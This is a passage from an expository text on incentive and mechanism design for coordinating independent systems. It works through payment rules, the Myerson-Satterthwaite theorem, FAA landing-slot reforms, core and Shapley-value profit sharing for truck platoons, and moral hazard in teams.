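A coordinator can also make each member's welfare depend partly on the welfare of the others. Maier calls this the joint utility approach and cites theoretical work in which it leads groups to behave consistently. Military training is one example, and firms can create the same dependence by sharing profits or owning part of each other.

The routing game shows how much sharing is necessary. A network that split its address block gained 1 and cost the other network 2. Suppose each network hands a share k of its own payoff to the other. Splitting then changes the first network's payoff by

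(1 − k) × 1 + k × (−2) = 1 − 3k

The gain from splitting is negative when k is more than 1/3. If the two networks pool everything and divide it equally, k is 1/2, and a network that splits loses half a point. Neither has a reason to split, so nobody has to monitor the address blocks.

Whether members pool costs as well as benefits can determine whether a member gains by contributing. In the weather example, a contribution costs one member 3 and brings each of the four members 2. If they pool both benefits and costs, the contribution adds 5 to the pool and the contributor gains a quarter of that, 1.25. If they pool only the benefits, the contributor still gets 2, a quarter of 8, but bears the cost of 3 alone and so loses 1. Costs are often harder to pool than benefits, because a member can overstate them and the others may not see much of the effort.

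Sharing profits also reduces independence. A firm that keeps only half of what it earns has less reason to improve its own system, and competitors that share profits may stop competing, which could cause legal trouble. The approach suits small groups whose members know each other's business well, but it would be hard to apply to tens of thousands of networks.

### From the obstacle to the means

The choice of means should start with what holds the member back, such as free-riding, fear of acting alone or conflict over terms.

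| What holds the member back | What to try first | Would a payment help? |
|---|---|---|
| The joint gain is too small | Leave it alone | Only if people outside the arrangement benefit enough to justify it |
| It doesn't know about partners or gains | Information, perhaps through a mediator | No; the member would gain without it |
| Its system can't connect | A gateway or wrapper | Only towards the cost of the work |
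| It would lose, although others would gain more | Payment, or infrastructure that lowers its costs | Yes |
| It prefers to free-ride | Access for contributors only, or pooled benefits and costs | Yes, if someone can check the contribution |
| It fears being alone | Equipment that is useful without partners, or a refund | A refund usually costs less than a reward |
| It wants different terms | An accepted body to decide, or a narrower standard | Only as compensation for the side that gives way |
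| A law or contract forbids it | A change in the rule | No |

Several rows may apply to one member. For example, a haulier might lack both a connection to the booking system and a reason to use it, and would then need both a gateway and a subsidy.

Payment is also the wrong choice when the coordinator can't measure what it wants. If it pays for each weather observation, it may get thousands of cheap readings from the same few rooftops and none from the mountains, where forecasters need them. A shared mountain station would cost more per reading but fill the gap. If members already contribute out of goodwill, payment may displace that goodwill.

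Members may also create a problem to be paid for solving it. The US Department of Agriculture's network withdrew about 3,100 routing entries without being paid. If a coordinator offered money for every entry withdrawn, other networks would have a reason to split their address blocks first and then collect the reward for merging them again.

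## Setting payments when members know things the coordinator does not

In the earlier platoon example, the follower saves 20 euros, waiting costs the leader 6, and a payment of 13 leaves each of them 7 better off. In practice, only the follower's owner knows the saving and only the leader's owner knows the cost, so a mediator has to ask both owners for these figures to split the gain evenly.

Both hauliers have a reason to misreport their figures. Suppose the mediator sets the payment halfway between the two figures it receives. If the leader claims that waiting costs it 10 euros, the payment rises from 13 to 15. If the follower also understates its saving as 12, the payment drops to 11. These false reports only move money from one haulier to the other. But if the leader claims 14 and the follower 12, the mediator finds no joint gain and lets both trucks drive on, and the hauliers lose the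 14 euros they could have shared.

Checking their answers would help only a little, because a mediator can measure how long a truck waited but not what else its driver could have been doing.

### Designing the rules of the game

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with this problem. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022), a tutorial for engineers, describes it as the art of writing a game's rules so that play ends in the result the designer wants. The designer looks for rules that will produce this result even though the players have private preferences and act in their own interest. Game theory, by contrast, usually takes the rules as given and predicts what the players will do.

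The tutorial borrows an example from Eric Maskin, who shared a Nobel prize for this work in 2007. A parent wants to divide a cake so that each of two children, Bill and Mary, believes they have at least half. The parent doesn't know how the children see the cake, so cutting it down the middle may leave one of them feeling cheated. Without finding out what either child thinks, the parent can let Bill cut and Mary choose. Bill expects Mary to take the better piece, so he makes the two as equal as he can by his own judgement, and Mary takes the one she prefers.

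For payments between members, economists commonly want a rule to achieve four aims:

- Efficiency: the members cooperate whenever this produces a joint gain, and only then.
- Voluntary participation: every member's participation constraint holds, so none expects to lose by joining.
- Incentive compatibility: honest reporting is each member's best choice.
- A balanced budget: the payments add up to zero, so the coordinator neither puts money in nor takes any out.

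Incentive compatibility can be strong or weak. In the strong form, reporting honestly is best for a member whatever the others report. In the weak form, it is best on average, given what the member believes about the others and provided that they report honestly too.

### Paying each member for its effect on the others

An auction can be designed so that bidders gain nothing by misstating what the item is worth to them. Suppose a railway has one free place on a train, and the place is worth 90 euros to one haulier, 70 to another and 40 to a third. *Coordination and Communication of Autonomous Subsystems in Cyber Physical Systems* (Li, 2020) gives the standard solution, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, the first haulier wins and pays 70. It can't lower that price by bidding 75, and if it bid 65 it would lose the place. The second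 haulier could win only by bidding more than 90, and would then pay 90 for something worth 70 to it.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, named after three economists, extends this idea to other joint decisions. The coordinator asks all the members for their benefits and costs and chooses the plan with the highest reported total. Each member then pays for its effect on the rest:

payment by a member = (the others' total if it were absent) − (the others' total under the chosen plan)

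If the result is negative, the member receives money. In the auction, the other hauliers would get 70 if the winner were absent and get 0 when it takes part, so the winner pays 70.

In the platoon, the leader gains nothing if the follower is absent and loses 6 if they travel together, so the follower pays 6. The follower gains nothing if the leader is absent and gains 20 if they travel together, so the leader receives 20. After these payments, each truck has a net gain of 14.

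Neither the follower nor the leader can gain by lying. The follower's report affects whether the platoon forms, but not how much the follower pays. The follower benefits from a platoon only when it saves more than 6, and an honest report produces one in exactly those cases. If it saved only 4 but claimed 10, it would pay 6 and lose 2. Similarly, the leader receives 20 whatever cost it claims, unless it claims more than 20, in which case no platoon forms.

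However, the mediator collects 6 and pays out 20, which leaves a deficit of 14, equal to the entire joint gain. The rule gets both trucks to report truthfully by giving each of them the whole joint gain, but the platoon produces that gain only once. An auction avoids this deficit because the railway owns the place it is selling and keeps the payment.

The rule also fails if the members collude. Two hauliers could agree to report a saving of 1,000 and a cost of 0. The follower would then pay nothing, the leader would receive 1,000, and the two could split the money. A coordinator that covers the deficit from public funds would at least need to cap the amounts members can report.

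### Why no rule achieves all four aims

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that any efficient, voluntary and incentive-compatible rule for a trade of this kind needs an outside subsidy, even if it is incentive compatible only in the weak sense. The deficit is therefore not specific to the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule.

Their theorem applies to one buyer and one seller who bargain over a single object. In the platoon, the leader is the seller and the object is its wait. Each side knows its own valuation but not the other's, and the two valuations are independent, so neither side can learn anything about the other's valuation from its own. Each valuation can fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand whether a trade is worthwhile. Each side values an extra euro the same however much money it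 already has.

The theorem holds because the rule must make it worthwhile for members to report honestly. A follower that saves 20 can pretend to save 19 and pay a little less, at a small risk of losing the deal. To prevent this, the rule has to leave a follower that saves 20 slightly better off than one that saves 19, and so on down to a follower that saves nothing, which can't be left with a loss because participation is voluntary. Adding up these steps gives the least that the rule must leave the follower, and similar steps give a minimum for the leader. If every worthwhile platoon is to form, the two minimums add up to more than the platoons produce.

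Core2Learn's *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* uses the usual textbook illustration, in which all values in the range are equally likely. Suppose the follower's benefit and the leader's cost can each be anything from 0 to 24 euros. Half of all pairs should then form a platoon. The average joint gain, counting the other half as zero, is 24/6, or 4 euros. An efficient, honest and voluntary rule has to leave the follower and the leader at least 4 euros each on average. That totals at least 8 euros, so somebody else has to put in at least 4 euros per pair on average.

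### Splitting the difference

A mediator without outside money could ask both trucks for sealed offers. If the follower's bid is at least as high as the leader's asking price, they form a platoon and the follower pays the leader the amount halfway between the two. Otherwise they drive separately. The budget always balances and no truck has to accept a loss, but the follower will bid less than the platoon is worth to it, and the leader will ask for more than it needs.

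With values from 0 to 24, this auction has an equilibrium in which a follower with benefit v bids 2v/3 + 2 and a leader with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 6. To check this for the follower, note that the leader's asking price a is then equally likely to be anything from 6 to 22. The expected gain from a bid of b is proportional to

∫₆ᵇ (v − (a + b)/2) da

The derivative with respect to b is v + 3 − 3b/2. It is zero when b = 2v/3 + 2, so the follower can't improve on this bid. A similar calculation works for the leader.

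The two trucks make a deal if the follower's bid, 2v/3 + 2, is at least the leader's ask, 2c/3 + 6, so the benefit v must exceed the cost c by at least 6. In the original example, the follower bids 15.33, the leader asks for 10, and the payment is 12.67. But if the benefit is 12 and the cost is 8, the follower bids 10 and the leader asks for 11.33, so they make no deal and miss a joint gain of 4.

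Only about 28 per cent of pairs reach a deal, although 50 per cent should. The missed deals are the least valuable, so the auction still captures an average of 3.375 of the 4 euros, or about 84 per cent. No balanced and voluntary rule can do better in this example.

Real hauliers would probably fall short of this result. It requires both sides to know the range of possible values and settle on these particular bids, and the same auction has other equilibria that capture less. Hauliers are unlikely to calculate their bids, though they may learn by trial and error how much they can shade an offer.

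### What each scheme gives up

The mediator could also announce a fixed payment of 12 euros and let each side accept or refuse. Neither has a reason to lie, because its answer can't change the price. A platoon forms only if the benefit is at least 12 euros and the cost at most 12, which happens for a quarter of pairs, with an average gain of 12 euros each. Averaged over all pairs, the gain is 3 euros out of a possible 4. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. For a coordinator that knows little about its members, the simplicity of a fixed price may be worth the loss.

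The coordinator could also run the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule and charge each truck 2 euros to take part, whether or not it finds a partner. The two fees cover the average deficit of 4 euros if both trucks join. But a follower with benefit v expects to gain only v²/48 from the rule, which is less than the fee when v is below about 10, so followers below that level would stay out.

| Scheme | Aim it gives up | Result in the example |
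|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Balanced budget | All worthwhile platoons form, at an average subsidy of 4 euros per pair |
| The same, with a fee of 2 from each truck | Voluntary participation | The budget balances on average, but only if trucks with little to gain have to pay too |
| Splitting the difference | Honest reporting and some efficiency | 84 per cent of the possible gain |
| Fixed payment of 12 | Efficiency | 75 per cent of the possible gain |

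The fee is easier to collect if hauliers agree to it before they know the details of each trip. Suppose they sign up for a year, during which their trucks' benefits and costs will vary over the whole range. A haulier then expects each of its trucks to gain 4 euros per pairing under the rule and to pay 2, so signing up is worthwhile. The coordinator must be able to hold hauliers to the contract when a trip turns out badly. A haulier that already knows its trucks will seldom benefit still has a reason to refuse.

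Better information can also remove the problem. If the mediator knew that waiting never costs a leader more than 8 and that following always saves at least 12, a payment of 10 would suit every pair. The theorem would not apply because the ranges of costs and savings would no longer overlap.

Trade can also become more efficient when there are more traders. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites results in which trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, presumably because a single trader then has little influence on the price. False reports might therefore be less of a problem for a platooning service with hundreds of trucks on the same road than for one that matches two trucks at a quiet junction. In their 2014 version of that paper, Garratt and Pycia drop the assumption about money and show that even two parties can sometimes trade efficiently. This requires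 that what each side will pay depends on how well off it is, which may matter more for a house than for a 13-euro payment. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend the theory to two parties negotiating over two assets, which is closer to a deal in which firms exchange several services at once.

### How airlines came to report their cancellations

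Money isn't the only way to reward honesty. US air traffic control got better information from airlines by changing who received the landing slots.

Bad weather can halve the number of aircraft that an airport can land in an hour. Since the early 1980s the FAA has responded with ground delay programmes, which hold flights at their departure airports so that they arrive when a landing slot is free. This is cheaper and safer than having them circle over the destination. The FAA decides how many slots there are, but the airlines are the first to know which of their flights will be late or cancelled.

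Under the old procedure, known as Grover Jack, the FAA assigned slots in order of each flight's latest estimated arrival time. In an example from *Optimization Model with Fairness Objective for Air Traffic Management* (Butler, 1998), a mechanical fault delays a flight due at 12:00 by an hour. If the airline reports this, the FAA moves the flight down the list to 1:00. A programme that adds another half hour then gives it a slot at 1:30. Airlines called this the "double penalty". An airline that reported a fault before a programme began could also lose its original slot, and with it the chance to land another of its flights at that time. *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013) quotes an FAA description acknowledging that airlines withheld information that would hurt them.

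An airline that reported a cancellation mostly helped its competitors. Butler works through a programme with 11 flights from three airlines, in which airline A cancels its first flight. The table gives each airline's total delay in minutes, calculated from Butler's schedules.

| Airline | Before the cancellation | After it, old rule | After it, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 35 |
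| C | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 50 | 50 |

The cancellation saves 35 minutes in either case. Under the old rule, A gets 10 of those minutes and its rival B gets 20. Under the new rules, A gets 25.

The FAA and the airlines developed the new rules together. The first, ration-by-schedule, assigns slots in the order of the published timetable, so an airline that reports a delay no longer moves down the list. The airline keeps its slots and can use them for any of its own flights.

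The second rule, compression, fills slots that an airline can't use. In Butler's example, A moves its second flight into the cancelled flight's 7:00 slot, which leaves its 7:05 slot empty. A's next flight can't arrive before 7:10, so the FAA's software gives the 7:05 slot to one of B's flights and gives A that flight's old slot at 7:10. A gets a usable slot in exchange for the one it gave up, and B's flight moves up five minutes.

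Trials began at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998, and the new system reached all major US airports that September (Jensen 1999, *Analysis of the Impact of Collaborative Ground Delay Programs*). *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues 2000) compared when the new system received notice of each cancellation with when the old one would have recorded it. On average, the notice arrived 48 minutes before the scheduled departure instead of 29 minutes after it. The 77-minute difference is a cautious estimate, since it assumes that the old system would have removed a missing flight as soon as its departure time passed.

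Better incentives explain only part of the improvement, because the airlines also got a new message channel at about the same time. Before that, they could tell the FAA's command centre about a cancellation only by telephone or as part of a request to substitute another flight. Predictions of departure times had also begun to improve before the trials, when airlines were already sending data but the new rules were not yet in force. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the channel and the incentives. The channel alone would probably have achieved less, because airlines would still have had a reason not to use it.

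Ball and colleagues found that compression itself reduced the delay assigned by the FAA by an average of 12.7 per cent across 539 programmes. They estimated that airlines could have achieved about half of this reduction by rearranging their own flights. Jensen studied four airports over nine months and attributed a reduction of 9.3 per cent to airlines' own substitutions and 5.6 per cent to compression. These figures cover only delays on the ground. An early assessment, NEXTOR's *Collaborative Decision Making for Air Traffic Management* (1998), could not determine whether the new system had increased or reduced delays in the air.

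The new rules left a loophole. Schummer and Vohra proved that compression gives airlines no reason to misstate when a flight can arrive, but they also showed that an airline can sometimes gain by keeping a slot it can't use, for instance by filling it with a dummy flight. Officials had worried about this in 1996. Kellogg Insight's *Which Plane Lands Last* suggests that the FAA would probably catch and punish an airline that did this, so the small gain would not be worth the risk. The FAA has since changed the programmes, which now run only in a mode called Unified Delay Program, according to NBAA's *Ground Delay Program*, so the loophole may have changed too.

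Airlines don't pay each other under these rules, so the budget balances automatically. The rules lose some efficiency because the FAA doesn't ask how much each delay costs. A slot may therefore go to a half-empty aircraft when another flight has a hundred passengers about to miss their connections. Asking about costs would give airlines new reasons to lie. Schummer and Abizada (2017) showed in *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* that full efficiency conflicts with each of three incentives: to report delays honestly, to report the cost of waiting honestly, and to cancel flights promptly. They proposed rules that aim only to leave no usable slot empty and to give airlines a strong reason to report cancellations at once.

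### Incentives that adjust as members react

Recent engineering work applies these ideas to systems whose members keep changing what they do. Li considers aircraft over a city, where the aircraft's operators keep their preferences private. A coordinator sets prices on the aircraft's actions, sees how each would respond, and adjusts the prices until the responses stop changing. The aircraft move only after this process ends.

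Even this takes a lot of information. Li proves that if the preferences have a simple quadratic form, the coordinator has to learn at least 2Nd² numbers, where N is the number of aircraft and d is the number of quantities describing each one's state. For 100 aircraft with three quantities each, that is 1,800 numbers. Li tested the method only in simulations and assumed that each operator responds to the current price alone. An operator that realised its responses would affect the next price might give misleading ones.

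Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, look for incentives that leave every member at least as well off as before and need no outside money. In their model, members choose quantities, such as how much to produce, and keep adjusting them to raise their own payoffs. A regulator taxes some members and subsidises others, and these transfers always add up to zero. The regulator wants the members to settle at a target that maximises some measure of welfare. At the target, each member receives

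transfer = η × (total payoff at the target − total payoff before) + (own payoff before − own payoff at the target)

Here η is the member's share of the joint gain, and the shares add up to 1. The first part of the formula adds the member's share of the gain, and the second returns the member to its original payoff. Yan and colleagues allow any nonnegative shares, although with three or more members, some divisions could give some of them a reason to leave together.

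With at least three members, the regulator can reach any target that does not lower the total payoff. With only two, it has less freedom unless it aims to maximise the total payoff.

The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- Each member's payoff changes smoothly with its action, with diminishing returns, and its slope never changes too abruptly.
- The total payoff and the regulator's measure of welfare are both strictly concave, so neither has more than one peak.
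- No member's action influences how the regulator updates the target or the incentives.
- Members can see one another's actions, and each moves in whatever direction raises its own payoff at the moment.

Actions in the model can also take any value, so it doesn't cover a yes-or-no decision such as whether to wait for another truck.

These results don't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the regulator knows most of what members would want to hide. The regulator calculates the transfers from the members' payoff functions, and the only thing it doesn't know is how quickly they react. Yan and colleagues distinguish their approach from mechanism design with private information.

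In the truck example, with equal shares, a joint gain of 14 and a cost of 6, the formula gives the leader 7 + 6 = 13 euros, the same as the even split. But if the regulator had to ask the leader for its cost and the leader overstated it as 10, the joint gain would appear to be 10 and the leader would receive 5 + 10 = 15 euros. Members can also manipulate the "before" payoff, as some electricity customers have done in schemes that pay them for using less than usual. The method therefore suits members whose costs the coordinator can measure or already knows, such as standard machines with published fuel consumption.

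Yan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network of 86 firms with research partnerships, in which each firm's costs fall as its partners produce more. Some firms earned less from their own business at the target, but the subsidies exceeded these losses, and all 86 ended up better off than without the scheme. The guarantee applies only once the members have settled, so a firm could lose money along the way and leave before it benefits.

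They also found that if the regulator's measure of welfare gives one member far more weight than the others, the best target may be one that does not raise the total payoff. Every member is then no better or worse off than before.

The guarantee also covers only the members. In another simulation, of four competing firms, the scheme raised every firm's price by between 8 and 30 per cent and left their profits unchanged. Yan and colleagues suggest this could help control inflation or deflation, but the firms' customers, who would pay the higher prices, have no say in whether to take part.

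## Dividing the joint gain so that no group leaves

Yan and colleagues' transfers keep each member at least as well off as before, but members can also leave in groups. Two hauliers who both gain from a large platooning scheme may gain more by running their own platoon. A coordinator therefore has to check any division of the joint gain against every group that could leave together.

### The core

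Suppose three trucks, A, B and C, could travel together. Any pair gains 14 euros, as in the earlier example, and a truck on its own gains nothing. In a platoon of three, the two followers would save 40 euros of fuel in total, but the trucks would have to wait longer to meet. If the waits cost 20 euros in total, the joint gain is 20 euros.

An equal split gives each truck 6.67 euros, which is better than driving alone. But A and B get only 13.33 between them, and they could make 14 without C. If they leave and take 7 each, C gets nothing, so C can offer A 8 to switch partners and keep 6 for itself. B is then alone and can offer C 7. Whichever truck is left out can make a better offer to one of the others, so the bargaining could go on forever.

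No other split solves the problem. To keep every pair from leaving, A and B must get at least 14 between them, and so must A and C, and B and C. Adding these three conditions counts each truck's share twice, so twice the total must be at least 42. The total must therefore be at least 21, but the joint gain is only 20. If the waits cost only 16, the joint gain is 24, and a split of 8 each gives every pair 16, so no pair has a reason to leave.

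Game theorists call any group of members a coalition. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the most its members can gain together without help from anyone else. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving. If N is the set of all members and member i receives xᵢ, a division is in the core when

Σ xᵢ over all of N = v(N), and Σ xᵢ over S ≥ v(S) for every coalition S

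For a coalition of one, the second condition is the participation constraint.

The core often contains many divisions. With a joint gain of 24, every pair gets at least 14 as long as no owner gets more than 10. A split of 10, 10 and 4 is therefore as stable as 8 each, though the owner who gets 4 would probably call it unfair.

### When no division is stable

If the core is empty, the coordinator can add money or make leaving less attractive. When the three trucks gain 20 euros together, a subsidy of 1 euro, paid only if all three travel together, makes a split of 7 euros each stable. Without the subsidy, an equal split gives each pair 0.67 euros less than it could make on its own. An exit fee of 0.67 euros per pair would hold the group together, and so might the trouble of arranging a new platoon. The least core consists of the divisions that minimize the largest gain any subgroup could get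 by leaving.

A limit on the length of platoons can also empty the core. Suppose four identical trucks can set off without waiting, each follower saves 20 euros, and no platoon may have more than three trucks. Two pairs would gain 40 euros in total, or 10 per truck. But any three trucks could also gain 40, so however the gain is divided, some group of three has a reason to leave the fourth behind. An exit fee would have to be at least 10 euros for the whole group to prevent this. With six trucks, two platoons of three give each truck 13.33 euros, and no group can gain more by leaving.

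Bai, Ru and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Optimal Platoon Formation and Stable Benefit Allocation in Mixed-Energy Truck Fleets*, prove that a fleet gains most by forming as few platoons as the size limit allows, because each extra platoon needs another lead truck, which saves nothing. When no division of the gain would keep every group from leaving, they calculate the smallest gain from leaving that the coordinator has to tolerate or offset.

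### The Shapley value

Since a core may contain many divisions, members need some other way to choose one. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule based on what each member adds. Imagine that the members join one at a time and that each newcomer receives whatever it adds to the joint gain. A member's Shapley value is the average of what it would receive over all possible orders of joining. With n members, it is

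φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole joint gain.
- Symmetry: two members that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
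- Null member: a member that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same members cooperate in two separate ventures, each member's share of the combined gain is the sum of its shares in the two.

Additivity is the hardest of these to defend as fair, but it is convenient because hauliers can settle each trip separately and get the same result as settling the whole year at once.

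For an example with unequal members, suppose trucks B and C can only follow. A and B together gain 14, A and C gain 10, and B and C gain nothing. All three together gain 22. The table shows what each truck adds in each order of joining.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 14 | 8 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| B, C, A | 22 | 0 | 0 |
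| C, A, B | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 11.33 | 6.33 | 4.33 |

A gets the most because no platoon can form without it. The split is also in the core. A and B together get 17.67 but could make only 14 without C, A and C get 15.67 but could make only 10 without B, and B and C get 10.67 but could make nothing without A.

However, a fair split isn't always stable. When the three identical trucks gain 20 together, the Shapley value gives each 6.67, and any pair would do better on its own. No division is stable in that case, but even when stable divisions exist, the Shapley value can fall outside the core.

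*Stable and fair benefit allocation in mixed-energy truck platooning* (Bai, Ru and colleagues, 2025) divides the savings in platoons of diesel and electric trucks. An electric truck saves less money by following than a diesel one, so the platoon saves more if an electric truck leads. In one example, two electric and three diesel trucks drive 300 kilometres. With an electric truck leading, each of the three diesel followers saves 21 euros and the electric follower saves 14.40, for a total of 77.40. The Shapley value gives each diesel truck 16.80 euros and each electric truck 13.50. This division is stable because no group of trucks would save more by leaving to form its own platoon.

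Now suppose an electric follower saves only 6 euros. The total gain falls to 69 euros, and each electric truck's Shapley value is 9.30. If one electric truck stays behind, the other four trucks still gain 63 euros. They would lose only 6 euros and would no longer have to pay that truck 9.30, so they have a reason to leave it behind. Its payment is high because it could have been the leader, even though the platoon needs only one leader. According to Bai and colleagues, the Shapley value is stable if the electric saving divided by the diesel saving is at least as large as the fraction of trucks that are diesel, which is 0.6 here. The ratio is 0.69 with the original figures but only 0.29 when an electric follower saves 6 euros.

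For unstable cases, Bai and colleagues propose a compromise that stays in the core and close to the Shapley value. With the lower electric saving, it gives the leader 6 euros, the other electric truck 5.48 and each diesel truck 19.17. They tested it against six other rules in 90 combinations of fleet mix and fuel saving, each with 12 trucks. The compromise was always stable, and a truck's share differed from its Shapley value by about 6 per cent on average. Equal shares and the Shapley value were often unstable.

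One of the rules that were always stable gave the leader nothing. This was possible because the model assumes that no truck has to wait, so leading costs nothing. A haulier whose driver has to wait would refuse such a rule.

### Calculating shares for many members

The number of coalitions doubles with each new member. Fifteen members can form about 33,000 coalitions, and thirty can form more than a billion. Calculating an exact Shapley value, or checking whether a division is in the core, can require every coalition's value. Finding each value may also take work, because the coordinator has to plan the best platoons for that group using costs that its members may misreport.

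The usual approximation is to draw joining orders at random and average what each member adds across them. The typical error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of orders drawn. For truck A in the example above, it would be about 0.9 euros after 100 random orders and 0.09 euros after 10,000.

Sorting members into types can make an exact calculation easy. If a platoon of n trucks has d diesel trucks and k electric ones, and a follower of each type saves f and e respectively, Bai and colleagues show that the Shapley values are

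diesel: (1 − 1/n) f
electric: (1 − 1/k) e + (d / nk) f

This works for a platoon of any size, but it ignores differences between trucks of the same type. A coordinator can also save effort by considering only the groups that could realistically leave, such as hauliers who already share a depot.

### Who gets to join

The core and the Shapley value take the list of possible members as given, and both assume that members can transfer the gain as money. *System of Systems Collaborative Formation* (DiMario, Boardman and Sauser, 2009) examines an earlier step, how independent systems come to form a whole, and describes it as a response to a "collaborative mechanism". Each member weighs the risk of belonging against that of staying autonomous, and settles for an option that is good enough. The process starts with a goal for the whole, then generates alternatives and evaluates them against several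 criteria. A "social function" then combines the members' preferences into a collective choice.

Ranking plans for the whole group may suit members whose gains are hard to price, such as agencies that want better rescue coverage. DiMario and colleagues report a positive result from a simple case study. But two members may still do better with a plan they could carry out together than with the group's highest-ranked plan, so the coordinator would need to check what each subgroup could do alone.

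The rule for sharing the gain also affects whom members will admit. Kutten, Lavi and Trehan (2018), in *Composition Games for Distributed Systems*, modelled researchers who form groups to compete for a grant. To qualify, a group needs a minimum total quality. The qualifying group with the highest average quality wins and divides the money equally among its members. If researchers can join any group just by naming it, either no group qualifies or everyone ends up in the same one. With n researchers, the best possible average quality can then be almost n/2 times that of the winning group.

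Requiring every member to agree on the list works much better. If any researcher can work with any other, and no set of researchers could all gain by switching groups together, the winning group has at least half the best possible average quality. But an equal split gives members a reason to reject good candidates, since a fourth member would cut each share of a 60,000-euro grant from 20,000 to 15,000 euros. Where some researchers can't work together directly, the average can fall almost to a third of the best possible. Kutten and colleagues restore the guarantee of one half by letting rejected candidates appeal and admitting those who would raise the average.

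### When sharing reduces effort

So far the joint gain has been fixed, but it often depends on how hard the members work, which in turn depends on how they share it. Holmstrom (1982) studied this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Border's (2004) notes on the result, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, describe the task as finding a way to pay members who can see the team's total output but not one another's effort.

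Suppose two hauliers maintain a shared booking system. If their efforts are e₁ and e₂, the system is worth e₁ + e₂, and the effort costs them e₁²/2 and e₂²/2 respectively. The surplus is largest when each effort is 1. The system is then worth 2 and the costs add up to 1, leaving a surplus of 1.

If they share the output equally, the first haulier receives

(e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2

This is largest when e₁ is 1/2, whatever the other haulier does. The other haulier also chooses 1/2, so output is 1, costs are 0.25 and the surplus is only 0.75. Each haulier puts in too little effort because it bears the full cost of any extra effort but gets only half of the resulting output.

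Unequal shares make things worse. With shares of s and 1 − s, the efforts are also s and 1 − s, so output is still 1, but the total cost is higher than with equal shares. Holmström showed more generally that a team can't reach the best level of effort if pay depends only on joint output and the team shares out all of it. Each member would need to receive a full euro for each extra euro it produced, but the team has only that one euro to divide among all its members.

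The problem grows with the size of the team. With n members and equal shares, each chooses an effort of 1/n, so total output stays at 1. A team of two achieves 75 per cent of the possible surplus, and a team of ten only 19 per cent. In *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) also found that small teams can write more efficient contracts when the employer sees only joint output, and their analysis of US survey data was consistent with this.

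Holmstrom's remedy is to bring in an outsider, so that the members don't always receive exactly what they produce. For example, the hauliers could split the output equally if it reaches 2 and give all of it to the outsider if it doesn't. If one haulier supplies an effort of 1, the other gets 0.5 after costs by doing the same and nothing by falling short. Both then have a reason to make the full effort.

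This penalty has several defects:

- If each haulier expects the other to do nothing, neither will work, because reaching the target alone would cost 2 and bring in only 1.
- Bad luck can push output below the target and cost hard-working members everything.
- The outsider gains when the team fails. It could pay one haulier 1 to fall slightly short and still keep almost 1 for itself.
- After a failure, the members and the outsider may agree to share the output after all. Members who expect this have less to fear from missing the target.

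A gentler scheme would pay each haulier the full value of the output, minus a fixed fee of 1. Each would then choose an effort of 1, and the payments would balance. But each haulier would bear the whole risk, losing 0.5 if bad luck reduced output by 0.5. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that remedies like Holmström's don't generally work when members dislike risk.

Rasmusen's alternative is a "massacre" contract, which fines all members but one when output is low. The exempt member, chosen at random, collects the fines, so no outsider is needed. The contract works because members fear a large loss more than they value a small chance of a windfall. Among contracts that pay out exactly what the team produces, it achieves the best effort in the widest range of cases. Independent owners seem unlikely to sign one, since they could stay out.

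Measuring contributions separately is usually better where possible. The hauliers could record who fixed which fault and pay for each repair. If the members can see one another's costs, they can also pool them with the output, as in the weather example.

### Sharing the savings from platooning

A platooning service can record who led, who followed and who waited, so hidden effort is a smaller problem there. *Game Theoretic Models for Profit-Sharing in Multi-fleet Platoons* (Johansson and Mårtensson, 2022) uses a simulation to compare ways of compensating the leader. Up to 29 trucks were due to leave the same place within half an hour and drive 200 kilometres to the same destination. A follower saved 105 Swedish kronor, while a leader saved nothing. Trucks could leave up to ten minutes late, at a cost of 10 kronor a minute.

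| Rule | How it compensates the leader | Average gain per truck |
|---|---|---|
| Equal profit | Followers pay until all have the same saving | Almost as high as under a single owner |
| Taking turns | Leading raises a truck's score, and the truck with the lowest score leads | Lower than with equal profit |
| Market | Leaders set a price for following them | Lowest of the three |
| No coordination | It doesn't | Lower still |

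Under the equal-profit rule, each follower in a platoon of three pays the leader 35 kronor, which leaves each of the three trucks with 70. Under the turn-taking rule, a truck that was due to lead had little reason to change its departure time, so some platoons didn't form. With more than eight trucks, turn-taking produced a larger share of followers than equal profit, but the trucks waited longer. In the market, followers spread out among several leaders when they could have formed one longer platoon.

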